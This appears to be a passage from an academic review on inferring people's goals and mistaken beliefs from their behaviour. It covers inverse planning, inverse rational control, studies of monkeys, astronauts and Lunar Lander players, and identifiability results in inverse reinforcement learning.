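Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested more precisely how much such judgements depend on attributing false beliefs. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks sometimes come. The student can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but he walks past it and around a building until he sees the Lebanese truck in the far spot. He then turns back and eats at the Korean truck. Observers conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had expected to find a Mexican truck behind the building, although none was there.

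The researchers' model is much like the one in the restaurant study, but without discounting. It puts roughly uniform priors over a grid of starting beliefs and utilities, subtracts a little utility for each step, and has the student update his beliefs from what he sees. Sixteen people rated the student's desires and initial beliefs in 73 scenes. The model's predictions correlated with their average ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs.

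Baker and colleagues then removed parts of the model to see which ones mattered. A version in which the student always knows where the trucks are had a correlation of about zero with the belief ratings, as one would expect, but its correlation with the desire ratings also fell, from 0.91 to 0.72. A version that ignored the effort of walking did about as badly on both. A simple rule based on which way the student moved matched the belief ratings as well as the full model did, but its correlation with the desire ratings was only 0.62. People therefore allow for someone's mistaken expectations when they judge what that person wants, even when they care only about the wants.

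A second experiment, with 176 people, reversed the problem. Participants knew which of three food carts the walker liked best, but could not see where the carts were or whether the two preferred ones were open. They had to work out the locations from the walker's search. The model's inferences correlated with their answers at 0.91, compared with 0.63 for the version without false beliefs. When the reward is known, as in the tennis example in the first section, a person's movements are evidence of what they have seen.

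These correlations may overstate how well the model describes people's judgements of behaviour in general. The first experiment had 78 possible scenes, and the researchers left out the five that did not fit a rational agent. Baker and colleagues also point out that people may plan well when they walk towards food, and may wrongly expect others to plan equally well in other settings. In those settings, human judges and a model that assumes rational planning could agree and both be wrong.

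### A forager with the wrong rates

In a simulation, the analyst can check inferences against the true answer. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) simulated a forager with known costs and deliberately mistaken assumptions, then tried to recover both from its behaviour. The method is called "rational" because it assumes that the agent acts in its own interest given its beliefs about the task, even though those beliefs may be wrong.

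The forager moves between two boxes in which food appears and disappears at random. Each box shows one of five colours, and redder colours make food more likely without guaranteeing it. Pressing a button opens the box. The food is worth 1, a press costs 0.3, each step of travel costs 0.2, and resting between the boxes brings 0.2. The forager knows how the task works, but not the true rates:

| Chance per time step | True value | Forager's assumption |
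|---|---|---|
| Food appears in box 1 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Food appears in box 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Food disappears from box 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Food disappears from box 2 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

It also assumes the colours are slightly more informative than they are. These assumptions make the forager impatient. Ignoring the colours, it estimates a 20% chance of new food one step after it has emptied box 1, when the true chance is 15%. After ten steps it estimates 65%, slightly below the true 67%.

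The belief family is broader here than in the restaurant study. The forager is uncertain about a hidden fact, whether a box contains food, and has mistaken ideas about how that fact changes. It still updates its beliefs correctly given those ideas.

Wu and colleagues fit the model by maximum likelihood, finding the costs and assumed rates that make the observed behaviour most probable. The analyst sees the forager's actions and the colours but not its beliefs, so the fitting alternates between two steps. The first computes how probable each sequence of beliefs is under the current parameter estimates. The second adjusts the parameters to make those beliefs and the observed actions more probable together. Each round improves the fit until it reaches a local maximum, which may not be the best fit overall.

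After 5,000 time steps, the estimates were close to the forager's real costs and assumptions, and the inferred beliefs about the two boxes correlated strongly with the forager's actual beliefs at each moment. The remaining errors followed a pattern in which the fitted forager expected food to appear faster and disappear more slowly than the real one did, and had a higher cost of pressing the button. These expectations make it press more often and the higher cost makes it press less, so the errors largely cancelled. In a new simulation, a forager with the fitted values chose actions, divided its time between locations and spaced its presses much as the original had.

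The café problem recurs within a small belief family. The immediate value of a press is the believed chance of food minus the cost, so overestimating both by 0.1 leaves that value unchanged. The two can still be distinguished because the believed chance rises as the forager waits, while the cost stays the same. Wu and colleagues accordingly attribute the errors to limited data and expect a longer record to reduce them. That expectation is reasonable for a forager that belongs to the assumed family, as this one was designed to do.

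The analyst also has to decide which parameters describe mistakes. Wu and colleagues treat the cost of pressing a button as a matter of taste. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, which simulates compulsive behaviour, gives each agent its own beliefs about every parameter of the task, including the costs. An agent that dreads cooking with dirty hands may overestimate how bad sickness would be, which is a false belief in this model. A helper observing the same behaviour would respect the person's strong aversion to sickness under the first approach but try to correct it under the second.

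### Monkeys and people

Two later studies used only simulated agents. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (2020) extended the foraging work to neural activity. Pitkow explains that the forager was an artificial neural network trained on the task, and that the researchers could look for the inferred beliefs in the network. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2020) adapted the method to continuous movement and recovered a simulated agent's assumptions.

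A real animal's beliefs may not belong to the assumed family. Kumar and Pitkow (2019), in *Belief dynamics extraction*, warn that a mismatch between the model and the animal can introduce unknown biases. They watched a macaque move between two boxes that released food after random intervals averaging 10 or 30 seconds. They used a statistical model to divide its behaviour into hidden states, without assuming what it believed, and chose the number of states by cross-validation. Some groups of states matched periods when the monkey seemed to be waiting for food. This approach assumes much less about the animal's reasoning, but the states are unlabelled, so a researcher still has to decide which ones represent beliefs. The method also does not estimate a reward, so the states cannot be used to infer what the monkey wants.

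Monkeys also differ from each other. In *Temporal Structure of Reward Availability and Sensory Uncertainty Modulate Allocation Dynamics*, Alefantis, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave three macaques a choice of three feeding patches, with colour cues of varying reliability. One monkey favoured the faster patches almost as strongly with poor cues (a correlation of 0.46 between its presses and patch quality) as with good ones (0.58). For another, the correlation rose from 0.20 with poor cues to 0.72 with good ones. A belief family with one setting for all three animals would misdescribe at least one of them.

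The schedule of rewards affects how much an analyst could learn from such data. In the first version of the task, food was equally likely to become available at any moment, so the monkey wasted little more than effort by pressing too early. Frequent pressing was therefore compatible with many beliefs about timing. Alefantis and colleagues later made the intervals more regular for one monkey, so that it lost more by pressing early, and added a cue that tracked progress towards the next reward. The monkey's typical wait between presses at the fastest patch rose from 1.3 to 10.5 seconds. The researchers leave fitting a POMDP to this behaviour for future work.

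Inverse rational control has been used more on steering tasks. *Rationalizing How Monkeys Catch Fireflies* (Chen, 2022) applied it to monkeys that used a joystick to reach a briefly visible target, the "firefly". The hidden fact is the monkey's position relative to the vanished target, which the monkey has to estimate from the apparent motion of the ground. The fitted model captured the monkeys' behaviour and suggested that they valued targets straight ahead more than those to the side. It also indicated that when the controls behaved unexpectedly, a monkey changed how much it relied on what it saw.

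Chen, Noel and colleagues (2024), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder during spatial navigation*, gave a similar task to 14 autistic and 25 neurotypical people in virtual reality. The autistic participants took more sharply curved paths and accelerated faster at the start. The difference between the groups in each fitted parameter was small relative to its uncertainty, but a classifier using all the parameters together separated the groups better. With 39 people and about ten parameters, a classifier will separate even randomly chosen groups to some extent, so this result needs a test on new participants.

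In a further analysis, Chen, Noel and colleagues (2026), in *Rationalizing sensorimotor deficits in autism spectrum disorder*, found that overall performance did not distinguish the groups, but the detailed paths did. They explain the autistic participants' more frequent and abrupt movements by a lower subjective cost of acting, and also find that the groups weigh sensory evidence differently. The estimated cost of acting cannot be checked against a known true value, as the simulated forager's button cost can. *Computational elements of natural vision* argues that people's uncertainty and costs are so hard to recover from everyday behaviour that researchers should begin with laboratory tasks that share the main features of natural ones but allow tight control over both quantities.

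In the 2024 study, participants' beliefs about how far the joystick would turn them separated the two groups more than any other parameter. These beliefs are about the effects of their own actions, which people can get wrong even when they can see everything around them.

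## Assuming the person misjudges how actions work

People can be wrong about what happens when they press a button, turn a wheel or fire an engine. The error is then in their internal dynamics M. An analyst who knows the real dynamics T can describe this error by changing one or a few numbers in T.

### Distorted chances

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give one-parameter formulas for two common biases, which they use to simulate reward inference. The first bias is the illusion of control, the tendency to overestimate one's influence over random events. The formula raises each true probability to a power n and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

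M(s′ | s, a) = T(s′ | s, a)ⁿ / Σₓ T(x | s, a)ⁿ

The sum runs over all the states x that could follow. When n = 1, the person's beliefs are correct. As n grows, the person becomes increasingly certain that the most likely outcome will happen, and as n approaches 0, every possible outcome seems equally likely. If an action works 80% of the time, a person with n = 2 believes it works 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04) = 94% of the time, and a person with n = 0.5 believes it works 67% of the time.

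The second bias is optimism. Here the formula multiplies each probability by a factor that depends on how good the outcome is:

M(s′ | s, a) ∝ T(s′ | s, a) · exp(ω[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)])

The reward R may now depend on the state that the person reaches. A person with a positive ω is an optimist, who overestimates the chance of good outcomes. A negative ω describes a pessimist, and ω = 0 gives correct beliefs. Suppose café A is open on 40% of mornings and is worth 2 if open and 0 if closed. An optimist with ω = 0.5 believes that it is open on 64% of mornings, so they value the trip at 1.29 instead of 0.8 and prefer it to café B, which is worth 1. A person with an illusion of control of n = 2 puts the chance that café A is open at only 31%, because they exaggerate the chance of the more likely outcome, which is that it is closed.

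This case shows that the first formula captures only a narrow form of the illusion of control. It exaggerates the probability of the most likely outcome, even if the person does not want that outcome and cannot affect it. With a fair coin, it leaves both probabilities at one half for every n, so it cannot describe a gambler who thinks they can influence the toss. The optimism formula can, if the gambler expects the side they have bet on. Neither formula can describe someone who believes that a disconnected button works, because both leave a probability of zero at zero.

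The optimism formula also makes beliefs depend on wants, so the analyst cannot work out the beliefs first and then infer the reward. In either family, the inferred reward depends heavily on the size of the bias. If the café-goer chooses A on 73% of mornings, p·u must be 2. An analyst who knows that A is really open 40% of the time would then infer u = 5 if the person has correct beliefs, u = 6.5 if the person has n = 2, and u of about 2.8 if the person is an optimist with ω = 0.5.

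### Misjudged constants

In physical tasks, an analyst can instead assume that the person knows the laws of motion but has the wrong value for a constant, such as the strength of gravity or the power of an engine. A single wrong constant affects the person's predictions in every situation, so the analyst has many chances to detect it.

Suppose a driver travelling at 10 metres per second starts to brake 25 metres before a stop line. The stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration. If the driver wants to stop at the line, they must believe the brakes slow the car by 2 metres per second every second. They might instead believe the figure is 5, which gives a stopping distance of 10 metres, and want to stop 15 metres before the line. At 20 metres per second, the driver would start braking 100 metres before the line under the first explanation and 55 metres before it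 under the second. The analyst can distinguish the two explanations by watching the same driver at both speeds. If the driver could hold an unrelated belief about the brakes at each speed, either goal would fit both observations.

### Drawing a path and catching a ball

Research on intuitive physics gives only partial support to this kind of family. In 1981 the psychologists Caramazza, McCloskey and Green asked people to draw the path that a pendulum's ball would take if someone cut its cord. One mistaken answer showed the ball continuing briefly along its arc and then dropping straight down. Reddy and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people ignore or underestimate inertia. A misjudged constant cannot explain that answer, because no value of gravity produces such a path.

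Smith, Battaglia and Vul point out in *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains* that only 11% of the people in the 1981 study gave this answer. They repeated the drawing task and added two computer games that require the same prediction. In one, players moved a bucket to catch the ball after a knife cut the cord. In the other, they chose when to cut the cord so that the ball would land in a fixed bucket. The screen hid the falling ball in both games.

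Only 7 of the 32 people drew paths roughly consistent with Newton's laws, but a Newtonian model with some noise best described how 24 of them played the games. The model has an adjustable constant, the effective strength of gravity on the screen. Players could not tell how far away the pendulum was supposed to be, and the same fall covers less of the screen if it happens further away. So for these games it is reasonable to keep Newton's laws and let a constant vary.

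An analyst who relied on the drawings would have chosen the wrong family for predicting play. A non-Newtonian rule best described how eight people played the games, but none of them had drawn paths that followed the same rule. *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* reviews a similar split in beliefs about falling objects. The mistaken idea that heavier objects fall faster affects people's predictions of falls they cannot see, but not how they time their grip when catching a falling ball. This complicates Manski's remedy of asking people what they believe, because they may report a different belief from the one that guides their movements.

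Errors that look like a wrong constant can also come from unclear perception. Neupärtl, Tatai and Rothkopf (2020) studied people sliding pucks against friction in *Intuitive physical reasoning about objects' masses transfers to a visuomotor decision task*. They note that earlier research had traced some apparent misconceptions about physics to uncertain perception combined with prior expectations. Someone who cannot judge a puck's mass well will lean towards the mass they expect. If an analyst assumed that this person held a fixed false belief about the mass, the fitted value would change whenever the person saw the puck more clearly.

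### Gravity and mass in recent experiments

Two recent experiments tested whether people act as if a physical constant had a particular wrong value. In *The predictive outfielder* (Aguado and López-Moliner, 2025), 12 people in virtual reality ran to where they thought a flying football would land. The simulated gravity was normal, 10% weaker or 10% stronger, and the ball's diameter varied by the same percentages. In the paper's model, the runner predicts the landing from how the ball looks, an assumed gravity g and an assumed diameter s. A runner who assumes normal gravity when the simulated gravity is 10% stronger will, at launch, overestimate the flight time by 10%, or about a third of a second in a 3.5-second flight.

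People's paths and timing matched the predictions of a model that assumes Earth's gravity and a standard-size ball well. Rival models in which runners use only what they see, and assume no value for gravity, predicted different paths. Participants received no feedback, so they had little chance to learn the altered gravity.

The equations also show how an analyst could separate errors in s and g. At launch, the predicted flight time is proportional to s/g and the predicted sideways distance to s²/g. A runner who overestimates both constants by 10% would time the landing correctly but expect the ball to land 10% too far to the side. An analyst could detect this mistake from the timing and the running path together, but not from the timing alone.

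In *Kinematic signatures in reaching movements during spaceflight*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) studied a case in which either a want or a false belief could explain behaviour. Astronauts reach for things more slowly in orbit than on Earth. They may be moving cautiously to stay safe and stable, or they may underestimate the mass of their own arms, which feel light in orbit but still take as much force to accelerate. Someone who believes their arm has 30% less mass than it does will apply 30% too little force for the acceleration they planned.

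Both explanations predict slower movement, but with different timing. A cautious reach is slow throughout, so its speed peaks later. A reach that starts with too little force peaks early, at a low speed, and then needs a correction to arrive at the target. Zhang and colleagues tested 12 astronauts before, during and after missions on the China Space Station. In orbit, peak acceleration fell in all three directions tested. Speed and acceleration peaked earlier, as a share of movement time, in the two directions in which the arm has more effective mass. In the lightest direction, the timing of peak acceleration did not change significantly. The slowing was also associated with corrective movements. These results favour the false belief over caution, and the researchers conclude that the error persists despite practice in orbit.

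Both studies fixed the assumed constant in advance. Aguado and López-Moliner used the value of Earth's gravity, and Zhang and colleagues simulated a 30% underestimate of mass, based on earlier research. Both studies tested whether a particular mistake predicts behaviour, which is easier than inferring an unknown mistake from behaviour.

### Fitting internal dynamics to known tasks

Reddy and colleagues address that harder problem. Methods that learn how a system works usually compare predicted outcomes with observed ones, but this does not work for internal dynamics, because the outcomes a person expected may never have happened. The analyst has only the actions, and must find beliefs under which those actions would have made sense.

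The method starts with several tasks whose rewards the analyst knows. Each task i has its own action values Qᵢ, but all the tasks share one internal model M with adjustable parameters φ. A quantity called the soft Bellman error measures how far the values and the model disagree:

δᵢ(s, a) = Qᵢ(s, a) − Σₛ′ M(s′ | s, a)[Rᵢ(s, a, s′) + γVᵢ(s′)]

If this error is zero everywhere, the values are exactly those of a soft-optimal chooser who believes M. The fitting procedure looks for the values and the parameters φ that minimise

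−Σ log πᵢ(a | s) + (ρ/2) Σ δᵢ(s, a)²

The first sum covers the observed actions and is small when the values make those actions probable. The second covers all states and actions and penalises values that do not follow from the internal model, with ρ setting the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, the values could fit the actions regardless of the internal model and would carry no information about the person's beliefs. With the penalty and fixed rewards, the procedure can explain a strange action only by changing the internal model or treating the action as noise. When states are continuous, the second sum has too many terms to compute, so Reddy and colleagues use a random sample of states and assume that the person expects one definite outcome from each action.

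A single task still allows the degenerate model from the first section, in which every action leads straight to the goal. Under soft-optimal choice, this would make all the buttons equally attractive. A model in which only the buttons the person pressed lead to the goal fits even better. Neither model would help work out what the same person wants in a new task. Adding a second task with a different goal rules out such models, because pressing a button in a given place cannot lead straight to both goals.

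The restriction to outcomes that some action could really produce takes the form of what Reddy and colleagues call an action-intent prior:

M(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b T(s′ | s, b) f(b | s, a)

Here f(b | s, a) is the probability that a person who presses a in state s intends the effect that b actually has. A person who has confused the left and right buttons has f(right | s, left) = 1. The prior allows this kind of confusion but excludes a person who believes a button moves them two squares when every button moves them one.

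On a grid of 49 squares with four buttons, the prior reduces the number of free parameters in the internal model from 9,408 (49 × 4 × 48) to 588 (49 × 4 × 3). If the analyst also assumed that the person confuses the buttons in the same way on every square, the model would need only 12.

### Scrambled buttons

Reddy and colleagues first tested the method on simulated users of such a grid. One user confused the buttons in the same way on every square, while another's confusion varied from square to square. The researchers collected 1,000 demonstrations for each training task. The method inferred the users' beliefs more accurately as the number of training tasks grew, and much more easily when the confusion was the same everywhere. The action-intent prior helped in that case, but its effect was mixed when the confusion varied.

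They then tried to infer the rewards of users whose buttons were scrambled in the same way everywhere. Their two-stage method learned the internal dynamics from tasks with known rewards, then used them to infer the reward in a new task. They judged each inferred reward by how much true reward a planner would collect by pursuing it. The two-stage method recovered accurate rewards. A method that estimated rewards and internal dynamics jointly did much worse, though better than chance, and a standard method that assumed the users' beliefs were correct failed to learn the rewards.

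The result shows how much an analyst can gain by allowing for false beliefs. It is weaker evidence on whether to estimate in two stages or jointly, because the two-stage method could use tasks in which the users' goals were given.

In another simulation, the user steered a moving object with arrow keys. The keys changed the object's acceleration, but the user believed that they set its velocity and that inertia did not exist, so the object swung back and forth around the target or left the screen. The method recovered both mistaken beliefs, using 1,000 demonstrations for each of 49 known targets. Like the simulated forager, this user was designed to fit the family of false beliefs that the method assumed.

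### Landing a spacecraft

To test the method on people, Reddy and colleagues asked 12 participants to play Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. Seven numbers, including engine power and game speed, control the game's physics. The landing site had nine possible locations, which gave the analyst nine tasks with known rewards. Each person attempted each task five times.

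The researchers could run the game's physics but had no equations for it, so they drew 100 random settings of the seven numbers and estimated how much weight each setting should have in the players' internal model. Game speed mattered far more than the other six numbers, so they then varied only speed. The setting that best explained the players' actions was slower than the real game. In a slower game, forces are weaker and motion is more gradual, which fits the players' tendency to crash as if they had underestimated gravity.

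The researchers used this model to help the players. A computer worked out which next state the player expected from each key press and took the action that would come closest to producing that state in the real game. With this help, the players' rate of successful landings rose significantly and their crash rate fell significantly. Their average agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7.

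These improvements show that the fitted model was useful, but not that the players believed the game was slower than it was. They may have known how fast the lander would fall but been unable to react in time. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who understand the real dynamics perfectly may still plan with a simplified version because planning takes effort. Assistance also reduced the lander's average speed by 30%, which could have made the game easier even if the inferred belief was wrong. For an analyst inferring rewards, any of these explanations might justify using the slower model. A teacher would need to know which is true, because telling players the correct speed would not help those who react too slowly.

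The method relied throughout on tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues say it can in principle learn without them, but that in practice this usually makes the correct internal dynamics too difficult to learn. With beliefs restricted to at most seven physical parameters, 45 landings per player were enough. The restriction therefore reduced the data needed to separate beliefs from values, but did not remove the need for it. The rewards were "known" only in that the researchers had written them. They included penalties for speed and tilt, so a player who enjoyed flying fast would have looked like one who misjudged the physics.

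### Neural cursors and students' misconceptions

An analyst with richer data can fit a larger family of false beliefs. Golub, Chase and Yu (2013), in *Learning an Internal Dynamics Model from Control Demonstration*, studied a monkey that moved a computer cursor through a brain-machine interface, which converts recorded neural activity into movement. Visual feedback reaches the brain late, so the monkey had to predict where the cursor was. The researchers used the neural activity and the known targets to jointly estimate the monkey's internal model of the interface, its moment-to-moment predictions and the length of the delay. The inferred model differed from the real interface and explained the neural commands significantly better.

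Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, extended this work to two monkeys. The real cursor followed the rule

xₜ = A·xₜ₋₁ + B·uₜ + b

where x is the cursor's position and velocity and u is the recorded neural activity. The researchers assumed that the monkey believed in a rule of the same form, with its own values for A, B and b. The matrix B describes how each recorded unit pushes the cursor, so with tens of neurons the internal model has many more parameters than the seven in Lunar Lander. The researchers could fit it because they had thousands of trials, knew the real rule exactly and recorded all the activity that drove the cursor.

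The monkeys reached nearly all their targets, but the difference between their internal models and the real interface explained about 65% of their movement errors. This figure depends on assuming that a monkey always aims straight at the target from where it thinks the cursor is. If a monkey deliberately took a curved path, the method would count the curve as evidence of a false belief.

A belief family can also be a list of distinct misconceptions. In *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012) start with a set of possible beliefs about how actions work and give each one a prior probability, which can reflect how common the misconception is. They then update these probabilities from a student's actions. They first applied the method to 127 students playing a biology game in which a microbe needs the right numbers of two cell components to survive.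 The beliefs inferred from the students' purchases predicted their scores on a later test.

Their second study compared inferred beliefs with what people said they believed. Twenty-five people learned to fly a spaceship whose buttons moved it in unknown directions. They then planned routes to given destinations and stated what they thought each button did. For the buttons they used, the most probable inferred beliefs matched their stated beliefs in 73% of flight plans. When the actions were consistent with several beliefs, the method tended to give these beliefs similar probabilities instead of choosing one. Stated beliefs are a more reasonable standard here than in the pendulum task, because people planned each route deliberately before the ship moved.

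The same approach works in arithmetic, where earlier research had traced many fraction errors to a limited number of incorrect rules. Rafferty, Jansen and Griffiths, in *Modeling students' fraction arithmetic strategies using inverse planning*, infer from a student's answers which of these rules the student tends to use. For instance, a student who answers 2/5 to 1/2 + 1/3 has probably added the numerators and the denominators separately. A list of rules is easy to interpret and lets a teacher correct a particular mistake, but a student whose misconception isn't on the list will be matched to the closest one that is.

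### Inferring the constants without known rewards

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* infers a reward and misjudged physical constants from the same behaviour. The method first trains one neural network to act well for every combination of parameters in the family. The network takes the parameters as an input, so the analyst can predict what a person with any of these beliefs and rewards would do without training a new network. The analyst then fits the parameters by maximum likelihood, as in the foraging simulation, averaging over the noisy sensations the person may have had. In the firefly task, 500 trials from a simulated agent were enough to recover its parameters closely.

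Related methods also work with data from people. *Putting perception into action with inverse optimal control for continuous psychophysics* (Straub and Rothkopf, 2022) analyses tasks in which people continuously follow a moving target. According to *Study protocol TransTAM*, which describes planned research on emotional disorders using this approach, a few minutes of tracking are enough to infer a person's costs of moving, how variable their movements are and what they believe about how the target moves.

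Restricting the possible rewards serves the same purpose in the firefly task as knowing the rewards did in Lunar Lander. The analyst assumes that the agent knows the basic structure of the task and wants to stop near the target, leaving only a few numbers in the reward and the physics unknown. If a real animal also liked to explore along the way, none of the allowed rewards would describe it, and the analyst could mistake its detours for confusion about the controls.

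## Working out what the assumption identifies

Before collecting any data, an analyst can check whether a belief family is small enough to be useful. The analyst works out whether unlimited observations of the person's choices would determine both the belief parameters and the reward, or whether several combinations would still fit equally well. The result depends on both the family and the rewards the analyst allows.

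### Why unrestricted rewards leave beliefs open

The reward log π(a | s), which reproduces any policy π whatever the person believes, belongs to a much larger set. Take any beliefs M and any function V that assigns a number to each state, and let

R(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σₛ′ M(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

A person with this reward and these beliefs will follow π exactly. When the reward is substituted into the first line of the soft Bellman equation, the two terms containing M cancel, leaving Q(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s). V also satisfies the second line because the action probabilities sum to one. The equation has only one solution, so Q and V are that solution, and the soft-optimal policy is exp(Q − V), which is π.

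Conversely, if a person with beliefs M follows π, their reward must have this form, with V as their own value function.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, proved this result for an analyst who knows the dynamics, and also explained it by counting. There are |S||A| rewards, but a policy has only |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers, so |S| numbers remain undetermined, one for each value of V. With ten states and three actions, there are 30 rewards and 20 observable numbers, which leaves 10 undetermined. The algebra uses only the dynamics that the person plans with, so it holds for false beliefs as well as true ones.

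Every M therefore has its own set of rewards that fit perfectly, so even a one-parameter belief family needs a reward restriction. Without that restriction, every value of the parameter would do equally well in a maximum likelihood fit.

Suppose a person wakes each day either well or ill and decides each evening whether to take a pill. They believe that the chance of waking well is 50% without the pill and p with it. Being well is worth w more than being ill, taking the pill costs c, and γ is 0.9. Today's health does not affect tomorrow's, so

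log-odds of taking the pill = 0.9·(p − 0.5)·w − c

The analyst sees the person take the pill on 73% of evenings, whether they are well or ill, so the log-odds are 1. If being well is worth 10, all of these explanations fit:

| Believed chance of waking well with the pill | Reward for taking the pill (−c) |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.7 | −0.8 |
| 0.9 | −2.6 |

The person in the first row enjoys a pill they think is harmful, while the person in the last row puts up with a nasty pill because they trust it. Each row comes from the formula above, with V set to 10 when the person is well and 0 when they are ill. A doctor who knows the pill does nothing should tell the people in the last two rows to stop taking it, but has no reason to tell the people in the first two rows to stop.

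### Changes to the reward that leave behaviour alone

Computer scientists describe the remaining freedom as two kinds of change to the reward. The first is potential shaping, which Ng and colleagues introduced in 1999. It takes any function Φ of the state and changes the reward to

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The reward may now depend on the next state s′. Potential shaping adds a reward when the person enters a state and takes it back when they leave, so along any infinite path the extra terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. The person cannot change where they start, so their choices stay the same. The function V in the previous formula has the same effect, with Φ = −V.

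The second change is redistribution over next states. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without altering the average that the person expects:

Σₛ′ M(s′ | s, a) R₂(s, a, s′) = Σₛ′ M(s′ | s, a) R₁(s, a, s′)

If someone believes café A is open half the time, they find it equally attractive whether it is worth 4 when open and 0 when closed, or 3 when open and 1 when closed.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards lead to the same soft-optimal policy if and only if potential shaping and redistribution can turn one into the other. This holds whether or not the planner expects noise in their own later choices. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result to continuous states and actions, and adds that rewards are also undetermined in situations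 the person never reaches.

For a person with correct beliefs, the ambiguity is harmless as long as the reward is used only in the original setting, because potential shaping and redistribution don't change the ranking of all policies under the dynamics and discount factor the person planned with.

The guarantee fails when the dynamics change. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies alike. A small distance limits how much a planner can lose by pursuing the wrong reward. But if an analyst infers a reward under one set of dynamics and uses it under another, rewards that fit the observed behaviour can be 1 apart, even if the two sets of dynamics are similar or differ in only one state.

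Skalse and Abate present this as a problem of transferring a reward to a new environment. Anyone who helps a person with false beliefs faces the same problem, because the reward fits the person's M but the helper must act in the real T. Even an analyst who knew exactly what the person believed could therefore give the wrong advice.

Suppose someone believes café A is open half the time, when it is really open on 40% of mornings. They might value it at 4 when open and 0 when closed, or at 14 when open and −10 when closed, perhaps because they hate a wasted walk. Both valuations give an expected value of 2 under their beliefs, so in either case they go to A on 73% of mornings. But a trip to A is really worth 1.6 on average under the first valuation and −0.4 under the second. A friend should therefore send them to A in the first case and to B, which is worth 1, in the second. Knowing that a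 closed café is worth 0 to them rules out the second valuation, and this is knowledge about the reward.

### Counting the unknowns

Restricting the reward function leaves fewer reward parameters to infer. Let d be the number that remain and k the number of parameters in the belief family. If d + k is larger than |S|(|A| − 1), the number of free parameters in a policy, the choices cannot determine all the reward and belief parameters.

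Economists often restrict rewards by assuming they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every state. Rawat and Rust explain that this leaves exactly as many unknown rewards as there are free numbers in the policy. If the beliefs and the discount factor are also known, the analyst can solve for every remaining reward, but doing so uses all of the policy's free numbers and leaves none for estimating a belief. With ten states and three actions, adding a one-parameter belief family brings the total to 21 unknowns for 20 observable numbers. A stronger restriction is to assume that the reward is a weighted sum of four known features, such as price and distance. Then d is 4, and a one-parameter belief family brings the total to only 5 unknowns for the same 20 numbers.

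A policy can have as many free numbers as there are unknowns and still not identify them, as the pill shows. Suppose the analyst knows that taking it lowers the person's utility by 0.8 and wants to infer two unknowns, w and p. The policy has two free numbers, one for evenings when the person is well and one for evenings when they are ill. But the same formula gives both numbers, so the second adds no information. The analyst can infer only that (p − 0.5)·w = 2, which fits both w = 10 with p = 0.7 and w = 5 with p = 0.9.

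The Jacobian reveals this kind of redundancy. It is a table with one row for each observable log-odds and one column for each unknown parameter, and each entry states how fast that log-odds changes as that parameter changes. For the pill, at w = 10 and p = 0.7, it is

| | Per unit of p | Per unit of w |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds when well | 9 | 0.18 |
| Log-odds when ill | 9 | 0.18 |

The rank of the table is the number of linearly independent columns. Here the second column is a multiple of the first, so the rank is 1. Raising p by 0.02 and lowering w by 1 would leave both log-odds almost unchanged. If the rank equals d + k, any small change in the parameters changes the log-odds, so the parameters are locally identified.

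For models without a simple formula, the analyst can build the table numerically. They choose plausible parameter values, adjust one slightly, solve the soft Bellman equation again and record how much each log-odds changes. This gives one column of the table, and repeating it for each parameter gives the rest.

The rank can depend on the parameter values, so it is worth checking at several of them. For example, a person who thinks the pill is useless reveals nothing about how much they value being well. Beliefs also affect how clearly choices reveal a reward. In the first café example, the log-odds rise by p for each unit of u, so someone who overestimates the chance that A is open responds more strongly to how much they like it. This is one way a known bias can make behaviour more informative, as Chan and colleagues found in their simulations.

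Even when the Jacobian has full rank, there may be a second solution further away. Suppose an action brings a benefit of 10 one step later and a cost of 10 two steps later. Its value now is 10γ − 10γ². If behaviour shows that this value is 1.6, γ could be 0.8 or 0.2. The Jacobian has a single entry, 10 − 20γ, which is −6 at the first solution and 6 at the second, so the rank is full at both. An impatient person barely notices the cost, while a patient one gives weight to both the benefit and the cost, but the totals are equal. If the discounting comes from a false belief that everything may end, the believed danger per step is about 19% at the first solution and 80% at the second.

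The same thing happens in published models. *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* describes a result by Abbring and Daljord (2020) on estimating a discount factor using an exclusion restriction, which is an assumption that some variable does not directly affect the reward. In one application, researchers assumed that the age at which a woman's mother died affects what the woman expects from having a mammogram but not how pleasant or costly the mammogram is now. Abbring and Daljord show that such a restriction can leave several discount factors that fit the data, though only finitely many. In a standard model of firms entering and leaving a market, two remain. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of known features, Komarova and colleagues show that there is usually only one solution for the discount factor and the weights.

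### Watching the person somewhere else

The analyst can also add rows to the Jacobian by observing the person in a second environment. Cao and colleagues prove that if the person acts on the same reward under two known discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of known dynamics, the analyst can recover that reward up to a constant without restricting it further. The constant does not matter because adding the same amount to every reward changes no choices.

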